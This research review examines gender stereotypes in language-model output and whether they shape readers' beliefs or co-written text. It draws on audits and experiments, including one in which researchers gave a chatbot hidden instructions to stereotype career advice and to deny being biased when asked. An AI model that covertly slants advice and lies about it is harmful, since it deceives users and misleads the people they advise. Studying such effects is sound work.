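The sceptic can still argue that one brief encounter with a familiar gender stereotype is unlikely to change people much. The experiment by Kiritchenko and colleagues supports this for text, and its groups of about 310 people were large enough to reliably detect an effect of about d = 0.22. The review by Forscher and colleagues also gives reason for doubt, because it found that changes in implicit measures did not account for changes in behaviour. Anyone who expects years of exposure to have a larger effect than a single session needs to provide evidence for it.

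But the sceptic can't claim that the effect is zero or that repeated exposure is harmless. Only 6.7% of the samples in the review came from studies that followed people over time, and only 3% came from studies that used intensive procedures over several sessions. Reliably detecting an effect as small as d = 0.1 would take about 1,570 people in each group. Effects of that size could still add up over a career, as in the promotion simulations, but only if the change in beliefs lasted and affected how people rate staff.

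### Distress without belief change

In Study 3b, Wang and colleagues asked 100 people to rate how personally harmful they found each kind of error, from 0 to 9. Participants rated stereotype-reinforcing errors 0.62 points higher than neutral ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.91. The difference was 1.06 points among women and 0.18 among men, but the interval for men ran from −0.23 to 0.59, so there may have been no difference among them. Women also rated reinforcing errors 0.73 points higher than stereotype-violating ones.

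Studies 3a and 3b differ too much in design to show that stereotypes upset people more than they influence them. In Study 3b, each person rated several kinds of error, which makes small differences easier to detect than in Study 3a, where different people saw different pages. The researchers also pointed out the errors in Study 3b and asked directly about harm. Wang and colleagues compare this to reading in the news that a program makes such errors.

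Chatbot users often have nothing to alert them to a stereotype in the text. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the students who worked with the biased chatbot noticed nothing unusual. People can hardly be upset by a stereotype they haven't noticed, and those who do notice one may resist it. Experiential and pragmatic harm may therefore affect different readers, and a lack of complaints would not show that a chatbot's text leaves beliefs unchanged.

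The 300 people in Study 4 rated how upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed they felt about errors involving 60 objects. Reinforcing errors again scored higher than neutral ones, by 0.67 points among women and, this time, by 0.33 among men. Women found reinforcing errors 0.25 points worse than violating ones, but men found violating errors worse, by 0.34 points. The men's stronger reaction to violating errors came from things people wear, such as lipstick that the software wrongly detected on a man. For other objects, men rated the two kinds of error about the same.

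Wang and colleagues suggest that the men may have felt their masculinity was threatened, or that the ratings may partly reflect hostility to transgender people. They argue that developers should give such reactions less weight. The study did not test whether men would be as upset by a suggestion of nursing as by the lipstick, but if some were, a developer who tried only to minimise distress would stop suggesting nursing to men. Deciding whose distress should count requires some account of what makes stereotyping wrong.

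### Wrongs that do not depend on consequences

The philosopher Lawrence Blum argues that psychology and media studies can inform such an account but that the question belongs to moral philosophy. Researchers who study language models often take a position on it in passing. Blodgett and colleagues count representational harm as a harm even when nobody loses a job, because they think language helps to maintain social hierarchies. Rauh and colleagues likewise cite the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, who showed how stereotypes serve to justify oppression. Both reasons concern the effects of stereotypes on society, so they don't depend on a particular woman losing a particular job, but they would be much weaker if stereotyped text had no effect on anyone.

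In *Stereotyping as Discrimination*, Erin Beeghly argues that people can wrongfully discriminate against others in how they think about them, even if they keep their views to themselves. In *Disrespect, Harm, and Wrongful Stereotyping*, she argues that stereotyping is wrongful when it is disrespectful or causes harm. On this account, a hiring panel member who privately discounts a candidate because she is a woman may wrong her by disrespecting her, even if she gets the job.

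If a chatbot ignores a woman's working circuit because of her name, its advice seems disrespectful even if she laughs at it and becomes an engineer. But disrespect is normally something one person shows another, and a chatbot probably has no attitude towards her. The responsibility might instead lie with a company that knew about the pattern and released the model anyway, or with the student who passed the advice on.

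Not every generalisation about a group is wrong. Wang and colleagues give the example of the stereotype that children are bad drivers, which few people consider harmful. Beeghly argues in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* that the theory that wrongful stereotyping fails to treat people as individuals is inadequate on any interpretation, and in *What is a Stereotype?* rejects the claim that judging individuals by their group is intrinsically wrong. The moral argument therefore has to be made case by case. It is stronger for the career advice that ignores a woman's circuit than for a story in which the nurse happens to be a woman.

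*Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) identifies a further kind of harm, which it calls aspirational: AI systems can narrow the shared ideas that people use to imagine their possible futures. A girl who keeps reading about male engineers may never picture herself as an engineer, and this would be a loss even if she later found another career she liked. Unlike disrespect, this harm depends on exposure changing how she thinks, so the saturation argument applies to it too.

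The moral argument is compatible with the fear that stereotyped text keeps women out of jobs, but neither supports the other. A developer who wants to avoid disrespect needs to know only what the model writes about men and women, while a regulator who wants to prevent unequal hiring also needs evidence about the people who read the text.

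## What current models write about gender and work

Supporters of both views accept that language models write stereotyped text, but the stereotypes have changed since researchers first measured them. GPT-2 mostly wrote about men and gave women a narrow set of traditional jobs. Many newer models write about women more often than men, even in some jobs that men dominate. But they still portray nurses as women far more often than carpenters, and at least one has described women as younger and less experienced than men in the same job.

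### Early tests

When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-2 complete sentences about what men and women do for a living, men made up over 90% of the software engineers. Only writers, reporters and sales representatives were split roughly evenly between men and women.

Two years later, *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek, Dockum and Sun, 2023) tested how four newer models interpret ambiguous sentences. One was "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", followed by the question of who was late. Grammatically, "she" could refer to either person. A model that answers "the nurse" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may favour the person with less power or the person mentioned last. To separate these explanations, the researchers swapped the two jobs and the two pronouns, which gives four versions of the sentence. Each explanation would produce a different set of answers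 across the four versions.

| Sentence | Choose the person with less power | Choose the subject | Choose the object | Match the pronoun to the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late | Nurse | Doctor | Nurse | Nurse |
| The nurse phoned the doctor because she was late | Nurse | Nurse | Doctor | Nurse |
| The doctor phoned the nurse because he was late | Nurse | Doctor | Nurse | Doctor |
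| The nurse phoned the doctor because he was late | Nurse | Nurse | Doctor | Doctor |

If "she" is changed to "he" and the rest of the sentence stays the same, only the stereotype would lead a model to a different answer. Across 15 sets of sentences like this one, the models were on average 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female job when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male job when it was "he". They pointed out that the sentence was ambiguous only 5% of the time.

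The stereotype had almost no effect when the sentence made clear who the pronoun referred to. When the researchers added names, as in "Mary, the doctor, phoned John, the nurse", the models matched the pronoun to the right person at least 97% of the time. The test therefore detects an association that a model relies on when a text is ambiguous. It doesn't measure how often users read stereotyped text, since few people ask a chatbot who an ambiguous pronoun refers to.

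*More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2023 study by Wan and colleagues of reference letters written by ChatGPT and Alpaca, an early open model. The letters more often described women in communal language, such as "kind" or "great to work with", and men in agentic language, such as "expert". A manager could send such a letter unedited to a hiring committee.

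### More women in stories

Chen and colleagues asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, for the opening of a story about a person in a given job. The prompt asked for the main character's full name but didn't mention gender. They repeated this 75 times for each of 106 jobs and inferred the character's gender from the first name. At least 80% of the characters were women in 35 of the jobs, and at least 80% were men in only five. By contrast, 82% of the main characters in stories by GPT-2 XL were men.

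When the jobs were ranked by their share of women, the order still followed the stereotypes. Suppose a model used to write 90% of nurses and 5% of mechanics as women, and now writes 99% and 30%. Both shares have risen, but nursing still ranks above mechanics. Chen and colleagues compared each model's ranking with one based on US employment figures and another based on people's ratings of how male or female each job seems. For all ten models, the ranking was closer to the one based on people's ratings.

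They suggest that post-training, which many researchers call alignment, caused the shift towards women. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then post-train it on example answers and human preferences so that it follows instructions and avoids offensive content. But GPT-2 XL differs from GPT-4o in much more than post-training, so comparing the two is weak evidence that post-training caused the shift.

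*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) reports a better test, using OLMo 3, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Four of these copies wrote 9,600 short narratives about people in 15 jobs, from prompts that didn't state anyone's gender. The odds that the model made the person a woman were 3.14 times as high after post-training as after pretraining. An increase of that size would raise the share of women in a job's narratives from 50% to 76%, or from 10% to 26%.

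Post-training can't be the whole explanation, because the pretrained model already wrote about women more often than their share of employment in nearly all of the 84 jobs considered for the study. However, the researchers had to word the prompt differently for that model, which may have affected the comparison. The training examples didn't explain the shift either, since words for women were only 7.7% more common in them than words for men, and most mentions of the 15 jobs referred to men. The differences between jobs remained very large. The odds that a carpenter was female were less than a hundredth of the odds for an artist, while the odds for a secretary were about eight times those for an artist.

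Two other studies of model-written stories also found more women. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) found an overall gap of only about 2% between male and female characters across 25 jobs, and imbalances more often favoured women. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) cites a study by Spillner in which ChatGPT's stories had too many women in both female-dominated fields and some male-dominated ones.

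### One gender per job

Models can also exaggerate a modest gender imbalance until nearly every worker they describe in a job has the same gender. For *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had four models produce more than 1.5 million profiles of fictional workers in 41 US jobs. In the typical job, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium gave every profile the same gender, while the most common gender accounted for 99% of GPT-4's profiles and 89% of Gemini 2.5's. Real jobs are much more mixed. If women hold 60% of the posts in a job and a model always picks the more common gender, its users will read only about women doing that job.

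The models usually gave each job the same majority gender as it has in reality. They reversed the majority in 27 of the 164 combinations of job and model, and in 20 of those 27 they made women the majority in a job held mostly by men. Women are 23% of US chefs, but all four models made most chefs women. Gemini made women 78% of engineers and 85% of software developers, compared with 15% and 20% in the workforce. The models exaggerated men's share most for truck drivers, construction workers and electricians.

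Whether women are over-represented overall depends on the method. Averaged across jobs, their share was somewhat too high. But when van der Linden and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all four systems together, women were 6.1 percentage points below their real share in the median job. When they fitted it to each system separately, women were above their real share for three systems and below it for Gemini, even though Gemini reversed the most male-dominated jobs. The results for individual jobs are easier to interpret than the averages.

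### More men in scripts and other languages

In their audit *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) found that models' answers shifted towards men. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.1, on 12 occupations and 10 household activities in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first asked the models directly who usually does each job or activity, then asked for a piece of media, such as a film or podcast, featuring a person of a given nationality doing it.

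When asked directly, the five general-purpose models gave answers that corresponded to an average of 44% men, but 66% of the people in the media they generated were men. For cooks, the figures were 16% in the direct answers and 79% in the generated media. The averages are approximate because the researchers had to convert answers such as "most often men" into percentages. The male share in the generated media was closer than the direct answers to the 75% that studies of real film and television have reported, so the models may have picked up the conventions of film scripts.

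The language of the prompt made a large difference. English prompts about people in India, Kenya or Nigeria produced only a small shift towards men, which was not statistically significant. The shift was four to six times larger in Hindi and Yoruba than in English, and about twice as large in Swahili, but there was no shift in Hausa. Someone who reads a model's stories in Hindi may therefore encounter many more men than someone who reads them in English. Kazemi and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and earlier story audits to the roles, nationalities and languages in their prompts, and to how researchers identify a character's gender.

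Users can't reliably correct this with an instruction. Asking for a balance of genders, or telling the model not to default to a man, made most models overshoot towards women. With GPT-5.1, asking for balance also lowered the correlation between the model's output and local people's views of who does which work, from 0.45 to −0.22.

### Age, experience and pay

Models also invent details about people whose gender the prompt indicates. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, used GPT-4o mini to generate 34,560 résumés in June 2024. Each prompt gave only a job and a name, and the researchers had matched the men's and women's names for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. The women in the résumés were on average 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.92 years less relevant experience. US census data show no such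 age gap in the workforce.

The researchers then had the model score all the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and age helped men more than women, so older men received the highest scores. The difference was small, about 0.04 points per year of age, or one point over 25 years. Young women scored higher than young men. Someone who writes a real résumé with a chatbot supplies the dates, so the model has little to invent. The pattern matters more for sample résumés, training materials and fiction, where nobody checks the ages.

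The salaries that models invented differed little between men and women. In the profiles that van der Linden and colleagues collected, three of the four models typically gave men and women in the same job identical pay, and Gemini typically gave men $750 more. The typical gap in the US workforce was $7,592 in the jobs the researchers could compare. The invented salaries don't show how models advise people, though, and the same paper cites research that found models gave women and men different advice on negotiating.

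When Gadhia and colleagues stated the person's gender, the pretrained model wrote narratives about women that were slightly more varied in content than those about men. Post-training greatly increased this variety for men but barely changed it for women, so the narratives about men ended up more varied.

### Choosing between candidates

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested whether models favour certain groups when choosing whom to hire. They built résumés for 177 US jobs and added text stating each candidate's gender, race and disability status. Each of 29 models chose between two candidates 70,800 times. Because the researchers had set every candidate's education, experience and skills, they could estimate how much weight a model gave to each of these and to gender.

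The 20 models that had been through post-training selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men. Given an equally qualified man and woman, they would choose the woman about 53% of the time (odds of about 1.13 to 1). The models also selected Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. The advantage for women was about as large as the advantage from one more year of education. Field experiments with human employers have found a 4% advantage for women on average.

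The researchers could also test ten of these models as they were before post-training. Post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, which works out to a rise from about 2.6% to 13.5%. However, the pretrained models hardly responded to anything in the résumés, and post-training also increased the weight of every qualification by 235% to 352%. The weight of gender therefore grew only somewhat faster than that of education or experience, and much of the increase may simply reflect models becoming able to do the task.

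Other hiring audits have found different preferences. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Nghiem and colleagues in which models preferred white men's names across 40 occupations. A name only hints at gender and race, while a block of text that states them may trigger what a model learned about discrimination in post-training. Real applications seldom contain such a block, so the 13% may not carry over to ordinary hiring. The experiment that produced the 13% concerns immediate allocational harm. Each model answered only "1" or "2", so recruiters would have no stereotyped text to absorb.

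### Associations inside the model

A model might contain a stereotype that doesn't appear in its answers. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for one in three small open models. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over sentences typical of experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and over sentences typical of beginners. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a direction, e, that runs from beginner to expert. They could then score any prompt by how far its own numbers, h, lie along that direction:

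E = h · e / ‖e‖

A higher E suggests that the model represents the user as more competent. To check that the direction e affects what a model does, the researchers added it to the model's internal numbers during a hiring task. One model, Gemma-2-2B, then recommended hiring 75% of candidates instead of 50%, and 25% when they subtracted e.

The researchers then asked the models work-related questions and added a line such as "For reference, I'm a woman". The user's gender had little effect on how complex the answers were. The paper concludes that gender did affect the models' internal competence scores, but the evidence is inconsistent. The caption of its main chart reports no significant differences by gender, and in the hiring task neither the scores nor the hiring rates differed significantly between men's and women's names. Some differences appeared in particular occupations, and their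 size varied between models. In Gemma-2-9B, white men received lower scores than Black and Hispanic women. The study shows that a model's internal estimate of competence can vary when its answers don't, but it gives little reason to think these models generally represent women as less competent.

A model's internal association can affect readers only if it changes the text. Kirsten Morehouse and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 strongly associated occupations with gender, but that this did not necessarily lead it to write biased cover letters. A model writing a cover letter is given facts about the applicant, so it has less to fill in with stereotypes. Fuentes and Mueller warn that unusual prompts or further training could make a hidden association show up in the text.

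### Why the results differ

These findings can all be true, because the models were doing different tasks.

| Task | What the model knows | What it has to supply | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a candidate | Gender and qualifications | A decision | Models selected women 13% more often (Wang, Shen and Thaler) |
| Describe a person | Name and job | Age, experience and character | Women were 1.6 years younger than men (Guilbeault and colleagues) |
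| Fill in an unstated gender | Job | A man or a woman | Women dominated 35 of 106 jobs and men five (Chen and colleagues) |
| Suggest a job | Gender | A job | GPT-2 made women babysitters and maids more often than men (Kirk and colleagues) |

Post-training can affect these tasks differently. A model that has learned not to discriminate may favour a woman when it compares two résumés, because the choice obviously involves fairness. When the model writes a sample résumé, the applicant's age doesn't seem to be a question of fairness, so an association learned before post-training can still influence the age it gives.

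The last two tasks look similar but can also give different results. Suppose a model writes 100 stories about engineers and makes the engineer a woman in 70 of them. When asked to suggest jobs for 100 women, it might still suggest engineering to only 2 and teaching to 40. An audit that counts women among fictional engineers therefore can't show whether the same model would recommend engineering to a female student.

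### What an ordinary user is likely to read

When asked in English for a story or a sample profile, models are likely to reproduce stereotypes about caring and manual work. A fictional nurse is almost always a woman, and a fictional electrician is almost always a man. In professional jobs such as engineer, doctor or scientist, the gender of characters varies by model, and some models now write mostly women. In the audit by Chen and colleagues, at least 80% of characters were female in about a third of jobs, and at least 80% were male in about one in twenty. In Hindi or Yoruba, models are more likely to show men in a wide range of roles.

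Less is known about how often users encounter stereotypes in text about real people, such as references, appraisals and career advice. Wan and colleagues studied letters from models that have since been replaced. Hossain and colleagues told their biased chatbot to stereotype, although the neutrally prompted one also leaned towards male-typed jobs. The story and profile audits are also dated, since even GPT-5.1 is no longer among the newest models.

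All these audits measure how often a stereotype appears per request, but not how often people make such requests. A teacher who uses a chatbot to write exercises may read about several fictional nurses a day, while someone who uses one mainly to fix spreadsheets may hardly ever read about any.

These results weaken the most familiar example supporting the view that biased text leads to unequal outcomes. A person who absorbed what recent models write in English might come to expect more female engineers than there are, but would still rarely read about a male nurse or a female electrician.

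## Whether people repeat a model's stereotypes when they write with it

A stereotype in a chatbot's answer can reach people who never use the chatbot if the user repeats it in a reference, an appraisal or a message to a friend. Three experiments on gender had different results. Students who worked with a chatbot that stereotyped wrote more stereotyped career advice. When people wrote stories with single-word suggestions, stereotyped suggestions affected the stories less than counter-stereotypic ones did. In a business exercise, an AI assistant made no measurable difference, but its suggestions contained no measurable bias.

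### Career plans written with a chatbot

Hossain and colleagues built two chatbots from Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. The chatbots differed only in their hidden instructions. The biased one had to suggest male-stereotyped jobs for men and female-stereotyped jobs for women, and to deny being biased if anyone asked. The neutral one had to avoid stereotypical jobs and rely only on the person's experience, skills and interests. To check that the instructions worked, the researchers had each chatbot, working by itself, write 400 career plans for men and 400 for women.

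The researchers then randomly assigned 123 students to write one plan each without AI (40 students), with the neutral chatbot (41) or with the biased one (42). Every biography contained two agentic experiences, such as running a debate club, and two communal ones, such as tutoring first-year students. The plan had to be at least 200 words long, name the career that best suited the person, and describe their strengths, preferred way of working and likely difficulties. Students worked in a laboratory, where they couldn't open other AI tools. Those with a chatbot had to send it three to fifteen messages.

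The first measure is the agency gap, the average agentic-language score of essays about men minus the average for essays about women. The second is the stereotype congruence rate, the share of essays that recommend a job stereotypical for the person's gender. A job is mixed if neither men nor women hold more than 60% of US posts in it. Essays that recommend mixed jobs count towards the total but never as a match. If six out of ten essays recommend a job stereotypical for the person's gender, one recommends a job stereotypical for the other gender and three recommend mixed jobs, the rate is 0.6.

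| Condition | Agency gap, students | Agency gap, chatbot alone | Congruence rate, students | Congruence rate, chatbot alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.117 | – | 0.450 | – |
| Neutral chatbot | 0.032 | 0.019 | 0.390 | 0.351 |
| Biased chatbot | 0.242 | 0.343 | 0.714 | 0.740 |

The biased chatbot changed the language only in essays about women. Their average score was 0.632 without AI, 0.644 with the neutral chatbot and 0.481 with the biased one. Essays about men scored 0.750, 0.676 and 0.723 respectively, differences that could easily be due to chance. In the plans that the chatbots wrote alone, the biased instructions also cut the score for women, from 0.591 to 0.288, and left the score for men almost unchanged. Hossain and colleagues print two essays based on the same biography, in which the essay about the man emphasizes agentic experiences that the essay about the woman leaves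 out.

### How firm the comparisons are

The evidence that the biased chatbot increased stereotyping is stronger in the comparison with the neutral chatbot than in the comparison with no AI. If the biased chatbot had no effect on the jobs students recommended, a difference from the no-AI group at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 2.4% of the time. That is below the usual 5% threshold but above the stricter 1.7% threshold that adjusts for making three comparisons. The result for the neutral chatbot comparison is below both thresholds.

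The agency gaps have the same problem. The gap with the biased chatbot was 0.125 larger than the gap without AI, but the published averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.27, which includes zero. The fall in agency in the essays about women is clearer, because it was statistically significant at the 5% level compared with both other groups, even after correction for multiple comparisons.

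The comparison with no AI matters more for judging ordinary chatbots, because the neutral chatbot was instructed not to be biased. Hossain and colleagues suggest that such a chatbot may reduce the stereotyping that students do unaided, since its users had the lowest congruence rate. But 16 of their 41 essays matched the stereotype, against 18 of 40 written without AI, and chance could easily explain that difference. When the researchers lowered the cut-off for a gendered job from 60% to 55%, the order reversed, with rates of 0.512 for the neutral chatbot and 0.500 for no AI.

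A low congruence rate can also hide a bias toward one type of job for both men and women. If a chatbot recommended engineering to everyone in a group with equal numbers of men and women, only the men's plans would match the stereotype, for a rate of 0.5. The neutral chatbot's users came close to this pattern, recommending male-typed jobs for 62% of the men and 60% of the women.

Some of the job labels are debatable too. The researchers matched the 56 occupations the students named to US employment categories. They matched "politician" to managers of social and community services, 74% of whom are women, so advising a woman to go into politics counted as stereotypical. They chose US figures because the model had learned mostly from Western text. The country where they ran the study doesn't publish figures detailed enough to use instead.

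All the students took the same course at one university, and 72% of them were men. Among the men alone, the agency gap with the biased chatbot was 0.264, so the result doesn't depend on the women in the sample. The study can't show whether women would repeat the stereotypes as readily as men. The students took part for bonus marks and may have cared less about the advice than they would for a real friend. They also had to use the chatbot, so the results don't cover people who would have ignored it.

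### Copying and believing

Hossain and colleagues did not measure whether the students had internalised the stereotype, and it can't be inferred from the essays. A student who pastes in a chatbot's plan can hand in the same essay as one who has come to think that women belong in caring work.

Copying would explain much of the result. The students' congruence rates of 0.714 and 0.390 were close to the chatbots' own rates of 0.740 and 0.351, as we would expect if most students used the job the chatbot recommended. The rates match less closely when essays about men and women are counted separately. On its own, the biased chatbot gave 93.5% of women a female-typed job and 54.5% of men a male-typed job. The students who used it gave 70% of women a female-typed job and 74% of men a male-typed job. Some of these students must have rejected its recommendations or asked questions that led to different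 ones.

Partial copying would also explain the change in language. Suppose students took 44% of their sentences from the biased chatbot and wrote the rest as they would have without AI. Essays about women would then average 0.56 × 0.632 + 0.44 × 0.288, or 0.48, which matches the observed score. Essays about men would average 0.70, close to the observed 0.72. The scores could therefore have changed without any change in what students believed, though this calculation doesn't prove that students copied 44% of their sentences.

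Hossain and colleagues asked the students how they had used the chatbot, and one possible answer was that it wrote the plan and they edited it. The paper doesn't report how many students chose that answer, or how heavily students said they had edited. Some students certainly work this way. *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays* (2025), which recorded keystrokes and pasting, describes a group of college students who had ChatGPT write the text of their essays.

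The argument for internalising rests on the students' lack of awareness. They knew the chatbot had influenced them but missed its slant. On a scale where 3 meant "moderately" and 4 meant "quite a bit", users of the biased chatbot rated its influence on the recommended career at 3.5 and on their writing at 3.9. Nobody in either AI group reported anything unusual about the suggestions, but the question was optional, and a slant like this is hard to see from the single biography each student was given.

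People also approve text that doesn't represent them well. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) compared how readers perceived the same writers through the writers' own words and through AI-assisted text that the writers had edited and approved. The AI-assisted text systematically changed readers' impressions of the writers and their opinions, so an approved essay is weak evidence of what its writer thinks.

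An AI assistant can influence what people write even when they don't copy its words. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about the effects of social media with an opinionated AI assistant. Topics the assistant suggested were more likely to appear in the final essay, even after the researchers accounted for text the writer had accepted directly. The researchers also interviewed 19 writers while replaying their sessions. The writers often began assessing a suggestion before they had finished forming their own ideas, then built on it, and they felt in full control because they could always change the text. In the same way, a student might see "social worker", think of reasons why it suits the friend who helped flood victims, and write the plan in their own words. The student would have adopted an idea about one friend,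 but not necessarily a new belief about women.

To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to measure something after students stop using the chatbot. They could ask each student to write a second plan, without help, about someone new. Or they could ask students for their opinions directly, as Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) did in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. In that study, which was about social media, both the participants' writing and their opinions shifted.

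Copying alone could still cause immediate harm, because the friend receives the advice whether or not the student agrees with it. The copied text matters for delayed harm mainly because it adds to what other people read.

### Single-word suggestions in stories

Baumler and Daumé tested much shorter suggestions, like those above a phone's keyboard. Of the 414 people whose stories they analysed, 340 could choose from up to three suggested next words as they wrote, and the other 74 wrote without suggestions. Each person continued seven openings, such as "I went to the doctor yesterday. The doctor said that". For each story, the researchers randomly set a language model, Llama 2, to suggest either words that fit a stereotype or words that went against it, for example "he" or "she" for the doctor. A larger model then classified the characters in the stories, and its labels agreed well with those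 of ten graduate students.

Stereotyped suggestions did not significantly change how often people made the doctor, the president or a detective's partner a man or a woman. Counter-stereotypic suggestions changed the proportions, but men still outnumbered women in all three roles.

| Character | Men per woman, no suggestions | Stereotyped suggestions | Counter-stereotypic suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
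| Doctor | 6.33 | 7.56 | 1.23 |
| Detective's partner | 6.44 | 10.29 | 1.37 |
| President | 14.67 | 34.33 | 2.38 |

These ratios leave out stories that never state the character's gender, which were most of the stories about doctors. The counts behind the ratios are more informative, and they can be calculated from the published test statistics.

| Suggestions | Stories | Male doctor | Female doctor | Gender not stated |
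|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 19 (26%) | 3 (4%) | 51 (70%) |
| Stereotyped | 159 | 68 (43%) | 9 (6%) | 82 (52%) |
| Counter-stereotypic | 175 | 43 (25%) | 35 (20%) | 97 (55%) |

Stereotyped suggestions raised the share of stories with a male doctor from 26% to 43%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. The ratio of male to female doctors barely changed because the share with a female doctor also rose slightly. Some people who would otherwise have left the doctor's gender unspecified apparently wrote "he" when the keyboard suggested it. The ratio without suggestions is also sensitive to small changes, since it is based on only three female doctors and would have been 3.8 with five.

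Counter-stereotypic suggestions led to more female doctor characters without reducing the share of male ones. For president characters, the clearest effect was a smaller share of men.

Writers rejected the keyboard's suggestions more often when the words would have made the doctor, president or detective a woman than when they would have made the character a man. They also resisted suggestions of a threatening president, who appeared in only 8 of the 162 stories where the model suggested one. When the model suggested a female detective, people who rated women as clearly more competent than men wrote one more often than people who rated men as clearly more competent. The survey asked how participants' closest friends saw each group, to make honest answers easier, so the ratings are an indirect measure of participants' own beliefs. People with elementary English overrode suggestions less often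 than anyone else, which may make them more likely to repeat a model's stereotypes.

### Why balanced suggestions don't produce balanced stories

Because writers reject female characters more often, a keyboard that suggests men and women equally often will still produce stories with more men. Baumler and Daumé estimate the size of this effect for detectives. When the model always suggested a man, women made up 8.9% of the partners whose gender was stated. When it always suggested a woman, they made up 42.3%. If the effect grows in a straight line between those two points, the percentage of women in the stories, y, depends on the percentage of suggestions that are women, x:

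y = 8.86 + 0.334x

In 2023, 26.3% of detectives in the United States were women. If a developer made the model suggest women at that rate, only 17.7% of the partners in the stories would be women. For 26.3% of the partners to be women, the model would have to suggest women 52.2% of the time. For half to be women, it would have to suggest women about 123% of the time, which is impossible.

The straight line is an assumption, since the experiment measured only the two ends. A real keyboard could also offer "he" and "she" side by side, and Baumler and Daumé expect that counter-stereotypic suggestions would then have even less effect. Still, the example shows why we can't predict what people will publish with a model's help from an audit of its output, because writers choose among the suggestions and can put back a bias that the developer removed.

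Baumler and Daumé also looked for gender differences in agentic language in stories whose opening had already set the character's gender. People writing with suggestions used more agentic language for Thomas than for Rebecca at a town meeting, and more for Mr Brown than for Mrs Brown in the classroom. Baumler and Daumé think the model's bias may have affected these stories. But the gaps were about as large without suggestions, so they may come from the writers themselves. The published test statistics imply a Cohen's d of about 0.42 for the town meeting both with and without suggestions, and for the teacher 0.38 with suggestions and 0.57 without. The gaps without suggestions were not statistically significant because far fewer people wrote unaided.

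After writing and watching a one-minute video of kittens, people answered a survey on how their friends saw men and women. Answers did not differ significantly between those who had received suggestions and those who had not. This comparison is a poor test of belief change because each person who received suggestions got a random mix of stereotyped and counter-stereotypic ones, whose effects could have cancelled out.

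### An assistant with no bias to pass on

In *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models*, Wambsganss, Su and colleagues (2023) asked whether AI assistance made students' reviews of a business plan more gender-biased. They recruited 179 people online to write in German about the strengths and weaknesses of a plan for ski instruction. Forty wrote without help, and the others could accept whole sentences suggested by GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Another 52 students reviewed classmates' plans in a university course and received general advice on matters such as sentence length.

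The researchers scored each word, w, by comparing how often it appears near male words, such as "he", and near female words, such as "she":

bias(w) = log [P(w | male words) / P(w | female words)]

If "leader" made up 2% of the words near male terms and 1% of those near female terms, its score would be log 2, or about 0.69. A word more common near female terms gets a negative score. The average score was 0.065 for reviews written without help, −0.099 with GPT-2, 0.115 with GPT-3 and −0.058 with GPT-3.5. None of the differences between these groups was statistically significant.

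The suggestions scored almost exactly zero for gender bias, so the students had no measurable bias to copy. GPT-2's internal representations of words did link men's names with careers and women's names with family, at 1.57 on a scale from −2 to 2, although a similar test on whole sentences found no significant association. Any such link had little chance of appearing in sentences about a ski school, and Wambsganss and colleagues acknowledge that the task was neutral and poorly suited to measuring gender bias. They had also trained the GPT-2 and GPT-3 assistants on earlier student reviews in which they had found no bias.

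Their measure could also have missed some stereotyping. Positive and negative scores cancel when averaged, so a review that linked leadership with men and kindness with women could score zero. With 40 to 50 people in each online group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.6 or more. Wambsganss and colleagues show that AI assistance doesn't automatically make writing more stereotyped, but not that people resist stereotypes when an assistant offers them.

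### Why the results differ

The strength of the bias explains why Wambsganss and colleagues found no effect. It can't explain why the other two experiments had different results, because both used models that researchers had told to stereotype.

The length of the suggestions is a more likely reason. A writer who dislikes the word "he" can replace it in a second, while a student who dislikes a chatbot's career plan has to think of another career and justify it. A full plan also supplies reasons, which can make a stereotypical choice seem well considered. Baumler and Daumé cite research by Dhillon and colleagues in which paragraph-length suggestions influenced writers' opinions more than shorter ones. But length may not fully explain the difference, since Wambsganss and colleagues offered whole sentences and found no effect.

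The experiments also differed in how much stereotyping could increase. Without AI, 45% of the career plans recommended a stereotypical job, so the rate could more than double. In the unaided detective stories, 87% of the partners with a stated gender were men. Stereotyped suggestions could raise that figure by at most 13 percentage points, while counter-stereotypic ones could lower it much further. The detective stories contain a small test of this explanation. Unaided writers made the partner a man more often when the opening said that the partner couldn't be trusted than when the partner was trustworthy. Suggestions of a woman had a significant effect only when the partner couldn't be trusted.

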